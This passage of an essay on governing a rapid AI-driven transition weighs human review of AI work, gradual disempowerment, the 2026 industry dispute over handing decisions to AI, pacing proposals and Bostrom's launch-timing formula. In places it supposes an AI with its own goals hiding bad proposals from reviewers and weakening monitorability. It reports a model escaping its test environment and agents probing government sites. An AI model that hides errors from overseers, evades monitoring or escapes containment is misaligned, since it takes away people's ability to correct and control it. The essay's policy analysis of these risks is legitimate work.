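| Hurried reviewer, who catches 30% | 6.3 times | 66 times |

The case for checking AI's routine work therefore gets weaker as AI improves, even if the reviewers are as good as ever. For some irreversible decisions, human review would still easily be worth the delay. Sending probes to other galaxies a year later would lose almost nothing, whereas the harm from a bad launch could be permanent. Air defence is at the other extreme. Refusing to fire at a real missile may be as bad as firing at an airliner, and a human who has three seconds to choose may only make things worse.

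Real reviewers would probably do worse than these figures if they had to work through a long queue. People tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias, and a busy reviewer has more reason than most to do so. If only one proposal in 200 is bad, someone who has just approved 150 good ones will be tempted to skim the next.

The calculation also assumes that bad proposals are honest mistakes. An AI system with goals of its own could hide its bad proposals where reviewers are least likely to look. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening.

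### Losing influence by steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, so rulers have to keep people reasonably content. AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence.

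Competition could remove humans from management without anyone intending it. Suppose two companies start at equal size. One waits for human approval of every major decision and grows by 50% a year, while the other leaves those decisions to AI and doubles every year. After five years the cautious company has 19% of their combined business, and after ten years it has 5%. This happens because customers and investors prefer the faster company, without anyone voting to remove humans.

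States face similar pressure. In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) recalls an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. An army that adopted them for that reason would be defending a political system based on human choice, but its officers would set goals in advance instead of approving each shot.

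*Why do we need social singularity?* (Castro, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control. Progress might be interrupted, because people who see their influence slipping away can use what is left of it to resist. The paper cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community.

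That is some evidence that voters would resist, although opposing a noisy building nearby is much easier than giving up a tool that helps with one's job. Timing matters more, because if voters lost influence over 40 years, they would have about ten American presidential elections in which to react, but over four years they would have only one, and they might not yet agree on what was happening.

### Handing over on purpose

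Other people think that humans should hand over many decisions to AI once it makes them better than people do. As Mills describes their reasoning, refusing to let AI take charge becomes irrational, and perhaps unethical, when it can cure diseases or prevent disasters more reliably than any person can. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

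The comparison works well for decisions with an agreed measure of success. Everyone wants fewer crashes, and regulators can count them and quickly take an unsafe car off the road. There is no equivalent measure for a fair division of the stars. An AI system might predict the consequences of each division perfectly and still have no way to show people who want different things from space that one division is best.

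The writer Scott Alexander defends a much broader handover. In an essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. If the AI really had good values and better judgement than anyone alive, it would be odd to prefer worse decisions just because humans had made them. Teslo asks how people could ever establish that an AI met those conditions, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

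Many who expect a handover don't want one. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo heard a similar view from someone at a large AI company, who saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought permanent rule by a benevolent AI was at least better than everyone dying.

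A third group holds that important decisions are legitimate only if humans make them, even if AI would decide better. Supporters of democracy already accept something like this when they reject a competent dictator. On this view, an elected parliament that would make the right choice 80% of the time should still decide even if AI would be right 95% of the time, because the people who have to live with the result are entitled to make their own mistakes.

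This view doesn't rule out delegation. Voters in many countries let central banks set interest rates and unelected judges settle lawsuits, while their parliaments keep the power to change the bank's mandate or the law. Setting goals for AI in advance could be legitimate in the same way, provided that people could later withdraw the AI's authority. Handing over an automated army might not meet that condition, since the army could refuse to return to human control. People who disagree about handing over decisions could often agree to start with the ones that are easiest to take back.

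### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies quarreled publicly over these positions in late 2026. Mills's 25 November article described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would hand over authority safely, and in many cases should.

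The article linked this to Amodei's remarks. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give instructions to humans, and described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

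Rival executives had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. As Castro reports, he denied believing that people should surrender their free will to AI and called the suggestion absurd. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the article had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control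 for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

Others disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thought the article's framing uncharitable. The closest thing to contrary evidence Mowshowitz found was an old company slide that, according to Mills, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubted that the slide had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

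Amodei's public position is clear enough from his reply, but anonymous sources can't show how many of his employees favour a handover. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they reject a future where people have no say in how society is run, and their companies all sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The harder problem is Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task. Assessing a tax return, ranking bids for a contract and checking whether another country has kept to a treaty are all tasks. A state that gave such tasks to AI one at a time, each for good reasons, could end up with AI doing most of its governing. A leader could sincerely oppose a handover throughout this gradual process, which Kulveit and colleagues describe.

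### If people set the pace

A natural reply is that if major changes need human consent, they can happen only as fast as humans can give it. The council with room for 30 decisions a year would need more than three years, rather than one, to make 100 decisions. Decisions that seemed about to merge into one period would spread out again, and political change would be much slower than research.

The reply is strongest for decisions that have no effect until people recognise them. A digital mind can't vote until a legislature lets it, however quickly the technology improves. The reply is weakest when someone can act without that recognition. A group with enough robots to seize a capital doesn't need a committee's approval, and it could build its robot army during the three years a committee might take to rule on whether such armies are allowed.

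People can also consent to many things at once. A single referendum could authorise AI to make the other 99 decisions that year, and the AI would then determine how quickly they were made. Requiring consent would slow decisions only if voters had to approve each proposal, or at least renew their consent often enough to be able to change their minds.

Whether people could vote without AI help would depend on how many questions they had to decide. Swiss citizens vote on national questions on up to four days a year. With four voting days, ten questions a year would put two or three on each ballot, which an unaided voter could manage. A hundred would put 25 on each, and most people would want an AI system to tell them which ones mattered. Because the ballot is secret, nobody could check whether a voter had asked one.

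Unaided humans could still take part in a fast period as voters or jurors on a few large questions, such as whether digital minds should vote or whether anyone may leave the Solar System. They would have much less chance of drafting the laws, checking compliance or negotiating against teams that used AI. Even an unaided vote could depend heavily on AI if AI systems had framed the question and written both campaigns' arguments.

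Keeping to a human pace would also mean losses, such as cures that arrive years later than they could have. Every country would have reason to fear that another was moving faster. In an essay that Mowshowitz discusses, the computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes people can stay in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the rest. Mowshowitz notes that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz expects every alternative to a handover to be worse or to collapse, except not building superintelligence.

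OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, accepts that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could give voters and legislators time to deal with one decision before the next arrived. Decisions about whether digital minds can vote and how to divide the stars might then come decades after the first transformative AI. The decision about who commands automated armies would still come early, because governments would have begun building them before anyone agreed on a limit.

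## Slowing the fast period or spacing out its decisions

Companies and governments partly choose the speed of the fast period through what they build, fund and allow. They can slow it by capping the capability of superintelligence, or by slowing AI development, which slows everything that depends on AI. They can also let technology advance but postpone a particular decision, such as who may leave the Solar System.

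Suppose technology is advancing ten times faster than normal, and countries will face decisions about automated armies, votes for digital minds and asteroid ownership a year apart. If they slowed technology to three times its normal speed, the decisions would come more than three years apart. A 20-year freeze on asteroid claims would delay only the decision about asteroids. A pause before the fast period begins would delay all three decisions but leave them a year apart.

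### Putting off a single decision

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is the best precedent for postponement. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither recognised nor rejected them, and it bars new claims for as long as it stays in force. A later protocol bans mining, and from 2048 the treaty's main members can call for a review of the ban. Countries have gone more than 60 years without settling who owns Antarctica or needing to. Postponing claims in space would be harder, because asteroids and other stars may be worth far more than anything under the ice.

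A moratorium on interstellar launches could work in the same way while countries discussed how to divide the stars. They would lose almost nothing, by cosmic standards, by waiting. But one secret launch could defeat the ban, because nobody could catch the probe and it could copy itself on arrival. The ban would therefore have to cover the equipment, above all launchers and large stocks of antimatter. Inspectors could look for these, though by then they might have to search much of the Solar System.

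A legislature can put off giving digital minds the vote without a treaty, simply by doing nothing. Waiting would be unjust to any minds that deserve a vote, so a country that wanted to wait fairly would also limit how many such minds companies could create. The decision about who commands automated armies is the least suitable for postponement, because a government that puts it off may still be building them.

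### Expiry dates and "if, then" agreements

A ban with an expiry date ends by default if the parties can't agree. Suppose ten blocs each have a veto, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given proposal. All ten accept it only 35% of the time. A ban that lapses unless everyone renews it then has a 35% chance of surviving its review, while a ban that continues unless everyone lifts it has a 65% chance. Interstellar launches can't be undone, so a ban on them would be safer if it continued by default.

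Expiry dates are more useful for rules that might be unjust. The humans who ratify a world constitution may want a veto over digital minds, and a 20-year limit would keep that veto from becoming permanent by default. The US Constitution included a similar limit, which prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day allowed, but the Constitution set no date for reconsidering slavery itself.

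Calendar dates work badly in a fast period, though. At ten times the normal pace, a ten-year rule would have to cover a century's worth of new technology. Negotiators could tie the review to an event instead.

"If, then" agreements do this from the start, because they take effect only once a specified condition is met. Under the space rules suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, nobody has to give up anything until the space economy has grown. The condition has to be one that no party can hide, fake or block. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only if 44 named countries ratify it. Several still haven't, so it is not in force 30 years later.

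### Constitutions that fix a process

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that people know too little about the best future to aim directly for it. He would aim instead for what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something good. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of deciding that left room for experiment. A world constitution of this kind would specify who takes part in dividing the stars and how they decide, but not who gets which stars.

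Rules about process can still determine outcomes. Amending the US Constitution requires three-quarters of the states to agree, so any 13 of the 50 can block a change, and the 13 least populous have less than 5% of the population. A rule that let any major power veto a division of space would likewise favour whoever was content with the status quo. A process-only constitution would also need a few firm prohibitions, for example on seizing power or launching probes early, because such acts might leave nothing to decide.

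### A convention when the explosion begins

MacAskill has proposed combining a short pause with such a process. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists his plan for a global convention under 26 January 2026, along with several pieces on an international project to build AGI.

A panel of leading experts would use tests of AI ability, figures on AI investment and economic data to decide when to declare that the intelligence explosion had begun. They would have to declare it before AI posed a serious risk of takeover and while rivals could still put pressure on the leading country, for instance by refusing to sell it essential equipment. But they would also have to wait until politicians could see the explosion coming and AI could help delegates deliberate.

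The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month from the declaration and to host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and didn't try anything aggressive, such as stealing the leading models. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still have the final word, as it largely did with the UN Charter.

Delegates would draft treaties on limits to further AI development, the spread of superintelligence, new weapons, democracy after the automation of armies and police, ocean and space resources, and the rights of digital minds. If they needed longer, they could extend the pause or agree to put off particular decisions.

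MacAskill's list has ten items, so a one-month convention would have about three days for each. The San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter took two months, even though the great powers had already agreed on most of a draft. A month is realistic only if negotiators do much of the work beforehand, which MacAskill thinks a scheduled convention would encourage. Ratification is another difficulty, because the US Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and companies could restart months before it votes.

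MacAskill acknowledges that the plan suits an explosion that lasts months or a few years. If it lasted weeks, the delegates might arrive too late, and if it lasted decades, ordinary politics could cope. He responds to the objection that a leading country has no reason to stop by saying that the pause would make theft, supply cut-offs and pre-emptive attacks less likely, and that the country's politicians might also fear for their own positions. One reader worried that countries could spend years waiting for a declaration while the dangers of gradual progress built up.

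### What AI companies did in 2026

In August OpenAI slowed its training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes work on securing its research systems, monitoring its models' reasoning and improving alignment. The company announced another pause in late September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that this pause began after a research model gained limited internet access and ended on 1 October. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

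Also in September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slowing down. He says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but that today's models can teach them more. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He wants outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then limits that companies in democracies agree on with government support, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

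Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into an outline for legislation with five elements, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could get longer.

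A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the delay is about seven days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes, as an optimistic case, that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits would then delay reaching that level by about six weeks. Even waits of 60 to 90 days would add only six to nine months, less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

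The wait would matter more if the loop in which each model helps build the next sped up. A 14-day wait would limit the loop to about 26 models a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. Each model could still be a big advance over the last, but a recurring wait could spread later decisions out, whereas a single pause would only delay them all.

OpenAI's leaders propose limiting the level of AI capability instead. In September, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete proposals for pacing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November proposed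 requiring companies to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. The measure is simple, but it could miss improvements from later training, better tools or running a million copies at once. Constantin also points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

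### What governments have agreed

Members of Congress have drafted rules that would bind every American company. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at ten times the normal pace, 15 years' worth of change would happen in that time.

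The American and Chinese governments have announced some cooperation but no slowdown. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Condon, Trump also told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". At their November meeting, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contains that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

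| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted voluntarily, as an experiment |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | In effect, from November to January |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal, with no first limit |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law |
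| US–China channel for AI incidents | Announced in September |
| US–China promise on military decisions | Spoken account only |
| MacAskill's global convention | Proposal |

So the only slowdowns in effect are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic can end them whenever it likes.

### Rivals and inspectors

A country or company that slows down alone may just lose its lead. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. But in 1963 the three countries agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, where tests would have been hardest to detect from a distance, and that ban lasted.

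Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his answer to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This works only for a while, because each month of delay that China doesn't match uses up a month of the lead. A long slowdown would therefore need China's agreement, which, like other bargains, would be easier to reach before anyone knew who was going to win.

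Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would go much further than Amodei. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using today's safe applications. A halt is in one way easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors don't have to judge whether a permitted project is going too fast.

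Any such agreement would have to cover software as well as chips. Inspectors can look for large data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling. But better algorithms could make existing chips more productive, and a company could hide those algorithms on a few computers. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to help with this. They would have the same access as employees, so they could see which models the researchers were using. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. But METR's visit to Anthropic showed a limit of the approach, because the company redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Getting foreign inspectors into Chinese or American military projects would be much harder.

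Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should set its own pace. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Amodei's later essay partly meets this objection by calling for legislation. He would let states exceed the federal rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. But if Congress passes nothing, the companies will still set the pace.

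### Emergency powers that last

To stop AI development everywhere, an authority would need to know where the advanced chips were and be able to shut them down. The same powers would also help it rule indefinitely. Time limits on those powers would be only partial protection. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

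MacAskill told Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between his opposition to concentrated power and his work on how an international project could build superintelligence. He prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country because the members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of five countries independently had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be about one in 3,000. The real figure would be higher, since the same technology would tempt all five governments at once. Members would at least have a reason to stop each other from using shared AI to stage a coup at home.

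Postponing particular decisions takes much less power than slowing AI. An agency that inspected probe launchers would not need to control the world's data centres, and it would be less dangerous if it outlived its purpose.

### The cost to people alive now

Slowing AI could also cost lives, because people die every day of diseases that superintelligence might cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. His calculations count only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, and that launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone. Launching immediately then gives them longer expected lives than never launching if

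(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. But few people propose never launching, and waiting looks better if it makes the launch safer. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year. The best wait is then 2.6 years. If safety work removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait falls to about eight months.

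Both results follow from a simple rule, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

*x* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (0.69 if the risk halves every year). With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 3.4%. After that, safety work lowers the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths during the wait.

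The result depends heavily on how many people would die during the wait. Bostrom's constant death rate of one in 40 a year is more than three times the present world rate of about 0.75%. It gives the right average lifespan but exaggerates how many people would die in the next few years. With the present rate, the formula gives a wait of a little over four years.

Longtermists would wait even longer, because they also count everyone who might live later. If the main downside of waiting were a 0.1% yearly chance that some other disaster ended civilisation, the same formula would give a wait of about seven years. If the only downside were losing the galaxies that move out of reach, the wait would be about 30 years, though we shouldn't expect safety work to keep halving the risk for that long.

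Bostrom often recommends rapid progress to AGI and then a brief pause before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His reasoning is a good argument against slowing medical progress for decades, but it hardly applies to a freeze on interstellar launches, which wouldn't deprive anyone of medicine.

### What a slower period would change

Spacing out the decisions would restore some of the case for saving. Suppose countries froze claims to the asteroids for 40 years and kept their word. At 5% a year, $1 would grow to about $7 before the decision, compared with $1.28 over five years. If the fund holding it had a 2% chance each year of losing its money or its purpose, it would have a 45% chance of lasting the 40 years, so the expected value would be about $3.10. Saving would then be better than giving now if a dollar spent on the later decision did more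 than about a third as much good as a dollar given now.

Donors would also have a better chance of finding wiser people to spend the money. Forty years is enough time to train several generations of negotiators, try out different rules for mining and learn from the failures. Voters could follow the arguments while relying less on AI, and replace their leaders several times before anyone made a permanent choice.

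But the freeze would not postpone the early hinge. Donors would still have to spend first on preventing an AI takeover or keeping automated armies under legitimate command. The freeze might also break down after ten years instead of 40, so donors would need to be able to use saved money at short notice. If governments had slowed AI itself, investments would probably grow more slowly than MacAskill and Davidson expect.

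Someone also has to negotiate the freeze while countries are still willing to accept it. A donor who cares mainly about who gets the stars may therefore need to spend some money early to help secure the treaty that would make it worth saving the rest.
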